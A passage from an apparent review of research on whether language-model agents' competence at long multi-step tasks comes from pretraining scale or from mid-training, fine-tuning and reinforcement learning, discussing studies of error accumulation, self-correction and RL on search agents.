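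An agent can fail a long task because it plans badly, lacks knowledge, or slips while carrying out a sound plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolates slips with a task that gives the model both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The researchers measured how often a model made no mistake up to a given turn. They also measured turn accuracy, or how often the model updated the total correctly at a given turn, whether or not the previous total was right.

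Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion were tested with instructions to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would take about 69 turns. Falling below 50% within 15 turns requires an average accuracy below 96% per step, so the model, which started near 100%, must have become less accurate as it went on.

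Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off, although the researchers didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. This is good evidence that size helps with long tasks in a way that short tests don't measure. The prompt contained all the information needed, so the larger models didn't need their extra knowledge, and most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. The benefit also didn't come simply from averaging out random errors, since taking the majority of several answers from a smaller model at each turn barely improved its performance.

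Most of the difficulty came from keeping a running total. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns when each turn stood alone. When they had to keep a total but were given the numbers directly, accuracy fell slowly. It fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

To find out why turn accuracy declines, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the text. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors themselves are reducing it, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

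Both effects appeared. With a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. But the same three models still became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history. This self-conditioning did not shrink with model size and, if anything, grew.

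Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict text picks up on patterns in its context, and a history full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who gets totals wrong. A model that predicts text better may therefore be more likely to continue the errors. With Andreas's invented encyclopedia, a network similarly inferred what kind of author it was reading and continued in that author's manner.

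Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, which has the model write out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that thinking may separate each turn from the ones before it. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the software removed old reasoning from the history. Another test gives the separation explanation some support, because deleting old turns also helped models that were not thinking. Deleting turns works for this task because only the latest total matters, but a coding agent can't safely discard the record of its earlier work.

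Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from copying their earlier errors. The researchers tested this by giving the models a history that included reasoning generated by a program, which makes the test less natural. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up its context sooner. The same instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3's thinking models.

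The remedy came from post-training, so it doesn't count as scale in the sense of the emergence hypothesis. Qwen3's developers used RL to train the thinking habit. That isn't necessarily agentic training, because RL for reasoning can reward answers to single problems without tools or an environment. The study supports emergence in that larger models execute a plan for longer, but counts against it in that they still need some training beyond prediction to stop their own mistakes from spreading. Even after that training, larger thinking models lasted longer than smaller ones on harder versions of the task with ten words per turn.

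Another test measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not process four words without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the version trained with RL to think, handled more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Some of this gain requires no RL, since models also improved a lot when they just wrote out their steps.

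All the models in this study had been through post-training, so the results don't show how size affects base models. Adding up numbers is much simpler than agentic work, where there are many possible actions and a mistake can often be undone. In this task, a run counts as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. To look for self-conditioning in real agents, Sinha and colleagues reviewed another group's notes on failed runs. They judged that 48% of failures on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. These figures are rough, because an agent may also repeat itself when it doesn't know what else to try.

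### Errors in a model's own words

Recovery requires a model to notice that it has made a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to do this because they don't know better. The test puts the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, a model that reads "the answer is 3" from a user who asked for 1 + 1 will correct it, but if the same sentence appears as its own answer, it may simply stop there. Tsui measures the gap as

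$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after making the same error itself has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial questions to mathematics with many steps. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

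Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot even without it. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after its own errors rose from 57% to 90%, almost level with the 91% of R1, its reasoning counterpart. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern within one model, reaching the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking off, 79% with "Wait" and 89% with thinking on. Qwen3's developers had applied RL and then fine-tuned the model to offer both modes, so RL training alone was not enough for it to correct its errors reliably when it answered directly. It needed to write out its reasoning or receive a word that prompted it to reconsider.

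These results are strong evidence for elicitation, at least for errors that a model can recognise. Tsui traces the blind spot to the polished demonstrations that developers use for SFT. In five common collections, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were unrelated to mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

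If Tsui is right about the cause, post-training may hide an ability that models gained from prediction. Tsui suspects that "Wait" works because, in pretraining text, a second look often follows such words. None of the 14 models was a base model, so the study doesn't show how large the blind spot is before supervised fine-tuning. The 5,306 records came from models that already had the habit. Like the 1,000 worked examples of long reasoning, they show only that a small amount of data can pass the habit on. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) addresses the lack of a formal account of why a model should find an error harder to detect once it has written it.

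The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it does not measure how often models overlook mistakes in normal use. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share. They may have missed many of the others because they lacked the knowledge, and a larger model might catch more of those.

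Some of an agent's mistakes cause a crash or a failed test, which the model sees as text it did not write. The blind spot should do less harm in those cases than when an agent misreads its instructions and nothing in the environment reveals the mistake. The two studies also suggest that the remedy depends on how many errors have built up. Adding one word is often enough after a single error, but asking for checks did not reliably help models that had already made many.

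### GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3

Released models offer a rough comparison between more pretraining and more RL. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scaled pretraining further than for GPT-4o, then used similar post-training methods, including SFT and RL from human ratings of answers. OpenAI had trained a smaller model, o1, with RL to reason at length before answering. Its successor, o3, had the same kind of training and could also use tools while reasoning. OpenAI has not published o3's size.

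METR estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% time horizon of around 30 minutes, and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). METR updated its set of tasks between the two estimates, so the threefold difference is only a rough guide.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on several agentic tasks. The most useful comparison is with deep research, an agent OpenAI built on an early version of o3.

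| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues in real software) | 38% | 68% |
| Setting up and running systems from a terminal | 40% | 78% |
| SWE-Lancer, writing code for freelance jobs | 20% | 46% |
| SWE-Lancer, choosing the best of several proposals | 44% | 51% |
| MLE-bench (winning at least a bronze medal in a machine-learning contest) | 11% | 11% |

GPT-4.5 trailed deep research widely on tasks where the model had to carry out the work, and narrowly where it only had to choose a proposal. MLE-bench does not fit this pattern, but deep research ran in a different scaffold from the other models on that benchmark. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 on most of the tests OpenAI uses to look for dangerous capabilities, but it matched o1 on MLE-bench and did slightly better on SWE-Lancer. Extra pretraining also brought some progress, since GPT-4.5 scored 2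 to 7 points above GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified.

More pretraining produced a somewhat better agent, but a smaller model trained with RL did at least as well on most tests. This is evidence against the view that scale alone is enough, though the comparison was far from controlled. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 for only a week, in a scaffold designed for o1, and different prompts or tools might have raised its score. The models also differed in their pretraining data and in how much they wrote before acting. The o-series models' advantage may come from thinking more at each step, in which case it is little evidence that they had learned to act over many steps.

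Long reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4.1 answers without a separate thinking stage, yet it scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*. GPT-4.5 scored 38%, though OpenAI may not have run the two tests in the same way. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the training to show whether the improvement came from better code in pretraining, agentic training or something else.

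### Why a base model's score can mislead

A direct test of emergence would put base models of increasing size into a scaffold and measure how long a task they can finish. But a base model has not learned the conventions a scaffold requires. It may format a tool call incorrectly, or invent the tool's output instead of waiting for the result. The run then fails even if the model could have solved the task.

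Even tuned models lose points for breaking the required format. In the running-total task, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote "39 + 51 = 90" when the instructions allowed only the total. Sinha and colleagues marked such replies wrong because they included forbidden working, but a scaffold that accepts only a single number would also reject them. Worked examples can teach a base model a format, as they did in ReAct, but examples of long tasks are themselves long, and Yao and colleagues found that complex tasks could need more examples than would fit in the prompt.

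For these reasons, Singhal and colleagues consider agentic benchmarks unreliable before post-training. Developers have tried indirect measures instead, such as how well a base model predicts unseen code and whether it can work out a file's final state from a series of edits. Another is a benchmark that turns agentic tasks into questions a base model can answer. In NVIDIA's experiments, measures of the first two kinds improved with mid-training but did not track post-training results closely enough to guide decisions. The best of them measured how well the model predicted the decisive turns in records of agents at work.

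Singhal and colleagues therefore compare base models by giving each the same SFT and then testing them. The short version of this SFT uses 33 billion tokens and focuses on agentic tasks. Using the same SFT makes the comparison fair, but it is still agentic training, and a lot of it compared with ReAct's 3,000 records. A higher score afterwards can show that one base model was better prepared than another, but not how much of the competence it had before the SFT.

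## Experiments that add agent records to the training text

Singhal and colleagues give every base model the same SFT, so they can vary the text it was trained on beforehand and test whether that makes it a better agent. In their first experiment at NVIDIA, they test whether adding records of agents at work to ordinary text about software helps. If prediction on ordinary text were enough, the records should make little difference.

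### What trajectories add to ordinary software text

Only 10% of the mid-training mixture is agent trajectories. Most of the mixture is pull requests and whole repositories, and another 20% repeats pretraining text so that the model keeps its general abilities. The rest is long documents, file histories and logs from building and testing software. The researchers used sequences of 256,000 tokens because much of this material is too long for the 4,000 to 8,000 tokens usually used in pretraining. For most programming languages, they kept only repositories in which at least a fifth of the code files import another file, so predicting one file well depends on having read others much earlier in the text.

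The million or so trajectories come from more than ten scaffolds. Singhal and colleagues included them to teach steps that finished software doesn't show, such as testing a change or recovering from a failure. Many are short. In an early snapshot of the collection, 17% had only one model turn and only 14% had more than 50.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict the tools' responses, which they otherwise left out of the loss. After SFT, this model scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% when the responses were left out. They suggest that predicting long, noisy file dumps and logs takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions.

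For the key comparison, they mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 100 billion tokens, once with the trajectories and once without. They then gave both versions and the original base model the same SFT on 100 billion tokens. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

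| Before the same SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Mid-training without trajectories | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Mid-training with trajectories | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Mid-training without trajectories added less than one point on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with that version, the full mixture, which included trajectories, scored 3.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.6 higher on Terminal-Bench. Mid-training without trajectories had lowered the Terminal-Bench score, so the full mixture's gain over the original model there was only 2.2 points. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

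On SWE-bench Verified, adding roughly 10 billion tokens of trajectories to mid-training raised the original model's score by 3.0 points, while extending its SFT from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens raised it by 2.6. This makes it less likely that the trajectories help only because they resemble SFT data and so act as more of it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, however, the longer SFT helped far more than the trajectories did.

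The trajectories made a bigger difference when the researchers changed the scaffold. The SWE-bench scores in the table come from the OpenHands scaffold. Averaged over six scaffolds, the original model solved 48.1% of SWE-bench Verified, the version without trajectories 49.9% and the version with them 59.8%. The original model solved 59.7% in OpenHands but only 42.1% in Codex, so it was evidently able to solve many tasks that it failed in Codex. Part of the trajectories' effect was therefore to make an existing ability usable with unfamiliar tools, which is closer to elicitation than to learning how to do long tasks.

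Mid-training may also increase the range of tasks the model can solve, not just its reliability. Singhal and colleagues infer this from pass@k, which rose by 2.3 to 4.7 points on all four tests after 500 billion tokens of the full mixture. But k was only 3 on the SWE-bench tests and 8 on Terminal-Bench, so the original model might have solved the same tasks with more attempts. The share of SWE-bench Pro runs that failed by filling the context window also fell, from 4.1% to 0.6%.

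On the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, the clearest gain came on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks written from scratch. Mid-training on 280 billion tokens raised the score after full SFT from 11.7% to 15.7%. With only a third as much SFT, the mid-trained model scored 12.4%, roughly matching the original model's score after full SFT, while the original scored 6.4%. Scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro fell slightly, so the benefit may be specific to long tasks. The researchers did not train a version of Super without trajectories, so the repositories and pull requests could have produced some of the gain on DeepSWE.

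Every model in these comparisons, including the original, received SFT on agent data drawn from about 430,000 trajectories. The study therefore measures what mid-training adds to a model that also receives agentic training, not how a model would perform without any. It still provides some evidence against emergence, because another 100 billion tokens of ordinary software text helped much less than a mixture that included trajectories.

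### Whether post-training has two jobs at once

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that using some trajectories in mid-training, instead of saving them all for SFT, helps because the model learns general agent behaviour first, such as how to plan a search or choose a tool. Otherwise, the model must learn this behaviour in post-training while also learning to match particular expert demonstrations, and they think these aims conflict. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the same laboratory at Alibaba, gives this reason for its own mid-training. It adds that the text used to train most general models lacks research-level questions and agentic behaviour.

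Su and colleagues tested the idea with AgentFounder, a model that answers hard questions by searching the web. They mid-trained Qwen's 30-billion-parameter base model on about 300 billion tokens, much of it synthetic and written without running any tools. To make the data, they collected facts about a person, place or thing and had a language model turn them into a question. One question about Paris describes the city's air show without naming it and asks which airline placed as many firm orders as options. A language model then wrote a plan for answering each question and the first tool call it would make. Another model rejected plans that seemed unlikely to find the necessary facts, which raised the share of good plans from 50% to 82%. For the same questions, a language model also wrote the reasoning that leads from the facts to an answer.

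They also rework old trajectories, including some discarded in other stages of training. At each step, a language model writes several alternatives to the agent's action. The new text lists the options in random order, followed by the agent's choice and its actual result, and ends with whether the whole attempt succeeded. The model being trained can therefore learn from failed attempts without the text presenting their steps as good ones.

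Su and colleagues fine-tuned both the mid-trained model and the plain base model on each of three SFT datasets. With each dataset, mid-training raised the average score on four tests by about six points. The gain on BrowseComp, which tests persistent web browsing, ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 points. On GAIA, where the plain base model already scored 67% to 72% after SFT, the gain was smaller, at 1.0 to 5.8 points. So a base model can become a capable agent without agentic mid-training, at least on some tasks.

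In a smaller experiment with 50 billion tokens, the plans and reasoning alone produced most of the gain. Adding reworked trajectories left the BrowseComp score unchanged, raised the score on its Chinese counterpart by 3.1 points and lowered the GAIA score by 2.9. The model probably learned how to break down a question and where to start, or picked up useful facts from the questions. It could hardly have learned to recover from a failed tool call, because nobody carried out the plans it read. A comparison where the model reads the same facts as ordinary text would help show whether the gain came from the facts or from learning how to approach a question.

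The evidence for a conflict between two jobs is weaker than the evidence that mid-training helps. Su and colleagues cite the mid-trained model's lower loss during SFT than the plain base model's (0.80 versus 0.87). But a model that has already read text resembling the demonstrations should predict them better whether or not there was a conflict. A more direct test would put the same trajectories into SFT for one model and into mid-training for another. Singhal and colleagues justify the extra stage differently, arguing that a very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL.

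The returns from mid-training diminished quickly. Over 315 billion tokens, AgentFounder's average pass@3 rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, and nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion. Larger models also scored much higher, with averages of 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9% for versions with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters. The early gains and the advantage of larger models are consistent with elicitation, in which training draws out abilities the model already has. The later gains are small but continue, so dedicated training may also add some competence.

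Tongyi DeepResearch starts from the same base model as AgentFounder and uses the same two-stage mid-training, but adds data from simulated environments in which the agent reads and changes a database. It then goes through SFT and RL. It scores 43.4% on BrowseComp, compared with AgentFounder's 39.9%, but RL may not account for the whole difference because the training data also differ.

### How few long examples are enough

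Base models such as Qwen's are trained on so much text that researchers can't tell which long tasks it included. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch, using only planning tasks set in invented worlds about alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. Each world has 200 categories of items, with recipes for making some from others. The agent starts with a set of materials, a few of them useless, and must make a target item within 20 steps. Short tasks need one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight and long tasks nine or more. The test tasks combine items from the training data in new ways.

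One experiment varied the format of the training examples. Some models learned to name the next action directly. Others learned to write out the goal, recall the recipe, check for missing ingredients and work backwards to something they could make before naming the action. Writing out these steps raised the average success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and by 46 points on long ones. Direct answers took less training to learn but generalised worse to new combinations. Most finished code resembles the direct format, since it contains the result without the reasoning that led to it.

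The other main experiment varied the number of longer tasks in the training data and trained every model for the same number of steps. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The percentages in the first column are shares of all training examples.

| Training examples | Middle tasks solved | Long tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short tasks, plus about 2% middle tasks | 51.9% | 1.3% |
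| All short and middle tasks | not compared here | 2.7% |
| All short and middle tasks, plus about 1% long tasks | not compared here | 11.5% |
| All short and middle tasks, plus about 8% long tasks | not compared here | 78.5% |

The model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of them, so it could do the individual steps, but it could not complete longer sequences of them. Adding a few longer examples to its training was enough for it to do so. However, training on medium-length tasks barely helped with long ones, and the model needed some long examples too.

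These results are evidence against the idea that a model competent at single steps will automatically be competent at long tasks. How far they apply to large models is uncertain. The model had nearly mastered five-step tasks but failed almost completely at six steps, so it may have learned how long a plan usually is rather than how to make one. Ordinary text contains arguments and programs of many lengths, which should make such a sudden limit less likely in a large base model.

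Men and colleagues also mixed in bad examples, in which the agent grabs ingredients without working out the recipe. With four good styles and no bad ones, the average success rate across the three task lengths was 79%. It fell to 26% with four bad styles added, and to 15% with eight. The models trained with bad examples almost never succeeded on long tasks. Pretraining text also mixes good and bad work, but a large model may have more clues to which is which. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment showed that a network can infer what kind of author it is reading, and a prompt can then steer it towards a competent one, but the planning tasks gave the model no such clue.

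The small model needed practice at single steps and then a few longer examples. Kimi-Dev, a model from Moonshot AI, was trained in a similar sequence on real software. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used mid-training, SFT and RL to train a Qwen base model with 72 billion parameters for a fixed pipeline, in which separate calls to the model find the right file, edit the code and write tests. Further SFT on just 5,000 public trajectories then turned the model into an agent that solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Singhal and colleagues, Kimi-Dev's mid-trained model needs far fewer SFT tokens than the plain base model to reach the same agentic performance.

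In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an even smaller dataset, with 78 examples averaging 42,400 tokens each. Sixty began with requests from professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 with requests that GPT-5 wrote from real pull requests. One request asks for a board game in five stages, from drawing the board to building an opponent that searches several moves ahead. People worked with an AI agent on each request until they completed it, and the researchers recorded the whole exchange. The trained model, also called LIMI, scored 73.5% on a test called AgencyBench, while GLM-4.5, from another developer, scored 45.1%. Xiao and colleagues also report a 53.7% improvement over models trained on 10,000 examples, and conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

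Both results are weaker evidence for elicitation than they first appear because of what the models had already learned. LIMI's model appears to have started from GLM-4.5, whose developers had put synthetic agent trajectories into its mid-training, as Su and colleagues note. If it did, the 78 examples refined a model that already had agentic training. Kimi-Dev had also trained on agent data before its 5,000 trajectories. Its mid-training included 20 billion synthetic tokens of reasoning and agent interactions, which the researchers repeated four times, making up about 80 billion of the 150 billion tokens in total.

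LIMI and Kimi-Dev show that a small amount of data can make a prepared model much better at long tasks, but not how much of that preparation ordinary text could have supplied. The experiment in which Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on 3,000 records is better evidence on this point, because PaLM was a plain base model from 2022, but the tasks took only a few steps. Yang and colleagues note that software agents trained from a generic pretrained model often fail to use their tools properly or get stuck repeating the same actions. A small dataset may therefore be enough for short tasks but far too small for long ones.

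### What the laboratories' budgets show

Several developers now use hundreds of billions of tokens or more for mid-training. The figures for GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next come from Singhal and colleagues' survey of other models' training.

| Model | Mid-training tokens | What is known of the content |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | About 1.55 trillion | 160 billion tokens of software-engineering data, built from about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests |
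| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Trillions | 600 billion tokens of repository data in 370 programming languages |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Up to 500 billion | About 50 billion tokens of trajectories |
| Kimi-Dev | About 150 billion | About 80 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interactions, counting repeats |

The totals overstate how much agentic training these models receive, since most of the text in the larger budgets is ordinary code and discussion. Developers also have reasons to limit the synthetic part. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes aiming for the smallest amount of synthetic data that lets the model reliably perform common tasks, because too much can make a model overspecialised and its responses less varied. Singhal and colleagues keep trajectories to 10–15% of their mixture, partly to protect later gains from RL.

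In NVIDIA's experiments, mid-training also taught a model pretrained on 8,000-token sequences to handle much longer ones. An agent needs that ability to read a long history, whether or not it was trained on trajectories. If a laboratory reports better results on long tasks after mid-training, some of the improvement may come from reading long texts more reliably.

This stage is evidently useful, since so many developers include it, if only because it shortens SFT or lets a model work in more scaffolds. To find out whether agents need it, someone would have to train a very large model on ordinary text alone and then test it as an agent. A company that wants the best product has little reason to use a major training run for that experiment.

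### Agent transcripts in ordinary web text

Such a test also depends on having ordinary text without agent records. Pretraining collections usually contain almost no agent interactions, but this may change as people publish transcripts of agents at work, for instance in bug reports or shared datasets, and developers collect them with the rest of the web. A future base model could then learn from thousands of long runs that nobody selected for its training.

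Such a model would be hard to classify as a case of either emergence or dedicated training. Its developers would have trained it only to predict web text, so its competence would count as emergent by the standard of deliberate selection. But some of that text would come from agents trained with SFT and RL. If the base model then finished long tasks with only a prompt, it might be imitating abilities that earlier models had needed agentic training to acquire.

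A model would probably learn less from agent transcripts that enter its pretraining data by chance than from selected ones. Pretraining normally trains a model to predict every token, including tool responses, and NVIDIA's agent scored about ten points lower when mid-training did the same. That experiment had no version without trajectories, so it doesn't show whether including them this way is better than leaving them out. Finished code written by agents can enter the training text in large amounts, but it doesn't record the attempts that led to it.

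Researchers could distinguish the hypotheses by training on text collected before language-model agents were common, or by removing agent transcripts from newer text and comparing models trained with and without them. The older text would contain fewer transcripts, but it would also lack recent software and knowledge, so a model trained on it might score lower for reasons unrelated to agency. Removing transcripts from newer text avoids that problem, but it works only if the filter can recognise them, including those that people have summarised or pasted into other documents.

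## Experiments with reinforcement learning over many turns

Mid-training and SFT train a model to imitate records of other agents' work. RL trains it on its own attempts, so it could find solutions that no record contains. In 2025, experiments on single-turn problems without tools suggested that RL mostly doesn't lead models to such solutions.

### Catching up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. For mathematics, they started from true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter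 base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics test, than its RL-trained version did.

This can happen if RL makes a model's common solutions more likely at the expense of its rare ones. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in 50 attempts. RL raises its success rate on one problem to 50%, but makes it less likely to try the unusual method the other requires. The average score rises sharply, but with 128 attempts the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model may never solve the second. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

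The results favour elicitation because the base models could already produce the solutions that RL was supposed to teach. On one competition test, the base model also solved almost all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it seldom got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, showed the same pattern, although there the researchers started from models that already had some post-training.

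SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so the smaller model had gained solutions it almost never produced before. RL's failure to do the same may be specific to these training runs, and Yue and colleagues suggest that one cause could be the lack of interaction with an environment over many turns. An agent receives new information during an attempt, such as a search result or a failed test, and RL may be able to teach it how to use that information.

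### Testing whether RL adds new tasks

Zhai and colleagues tested this with an agent that answers questions by searching. They measured success with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. They ran $n$ attempts at each limit, counted the $c_T$ that succeeded, and calculated

$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

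The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ all failed. If 2 of 64 attempts at a question succeeded, PASS@(8,T) is 24% and PASS@(64,T) is 100%. The measure includes $T$ because more attempts can't replace more rounds when the second search depends on the result of the first.

The researchers used three types of problem, with 100 test problems of each. Mathematics without tools served as a control. Comparison questions needed two searches, in either order. Bridge questions, such as the one about a film director's nationality, needed two searches in sequence. The researchers trained one copy of the starting model with SFT and another with RL, both on the same 200 other questions, half comparison and half bridge. The table shows how many test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching where the problem allowed it.

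| Problem type | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained and lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the bridge questions, the RL-trained model did slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead grew to four points at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse, with RL ahead when the models had few attempts and behind when they had many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged the set of questions the agent could solve, specifically where one search depends on another.

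Too few questions changed between right and wrong to support that conclusion. If RL had no effect, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time (exact sign test). In the control, SFT on search questions gained five mathematics problems and lost none. That split is even more uneven than RL's, and chance is the likely explanation because there is no obvious reason for search training to improve mathematics. RL also gained five and lost one on the comparison questions, so the gain doesn't seem to be specific to searches in sequence.

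A model that fails a question 64 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate were 1%, it would have a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by simulating new attempts at each question's observed success rate. A question with no observed successes therefore has none in any simulation, so this method can't show whether the starting model would have solved it with more attempts.

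In each of the five bridge questions that only the RL-trained model solved, the starting model's first search found the right person or thing, but the model then repeated the question, searched for something too specific, or picked the wrong name from the text. The RL-trained model usually made nearly the same first search and copied the right name into the next one. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a shift of probability among strategies the model already had. That account is close to elicitation and also fits what Qu calls a composition-limited task, where a model can do the parts but seldom joins them.

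The experiment also provides little evidence about where long-horizon competence comes from, because the starting model was not a true base model and each question came with only ten paragraphs to search. Neither the starting model nor the RL-trained one gained much from more than two rounds, so RL did not train the agent to work for longer.

### Imitation and RL on the same problems

The difference between the two kinds of training is better supported. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the RL-trained model solved nine. A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time by chance. The model also did worse after SFT than before it, solving three questions it had previously missed but missing seven it had previously solved.

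SFT seems to have made the agent too uniform. Over 64 attempts at a question, the starting model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches and the RL-trained model 45, but the fine-tuned model tried only 15. The demonstrations it was trained on all followed one of two templates, which Zhai and colleagues filled in from notes on where the evidence was. In every demonstration, the search went straight to the right page title, so none showed a failed search or what to do after one.

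Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning signal, because both models were trained on the same 200 questions. But RL involved far more training. SFT consisted of three passes over 200 demonstrations and took about 12 minutes, while RL took 55 hours and used 16,000 of the model's own attempts. Part of RL's advantage could therefore come from its much larger and more varied experience. SFT on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations, including some with mistakes and corrections, might have closed the gap.

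SFT did better than RL on comparison questions, where the fine-tuned model succeeded on 39.8% of single attempts and the RL-trained model on 27.8%. Two fixed templates were enough for a routine of two independent searches, but not for one where the agent had to adapt its second search to what it had just read. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model can widen the range of problems a smaller one solves. Together, these results suggest that the source of the demonstrations matters as much as the choice between imitation and RL.

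### Better recovery without better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined models' attempts at tasks to find out what RL had changed. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises the program. BFCL tests whether it calls software tools correctly, and in InterCode-SQL it queries a database. The researchers call the starting models "base", but Qwen's developers use the model names given in the paper for models that have already had post-training.

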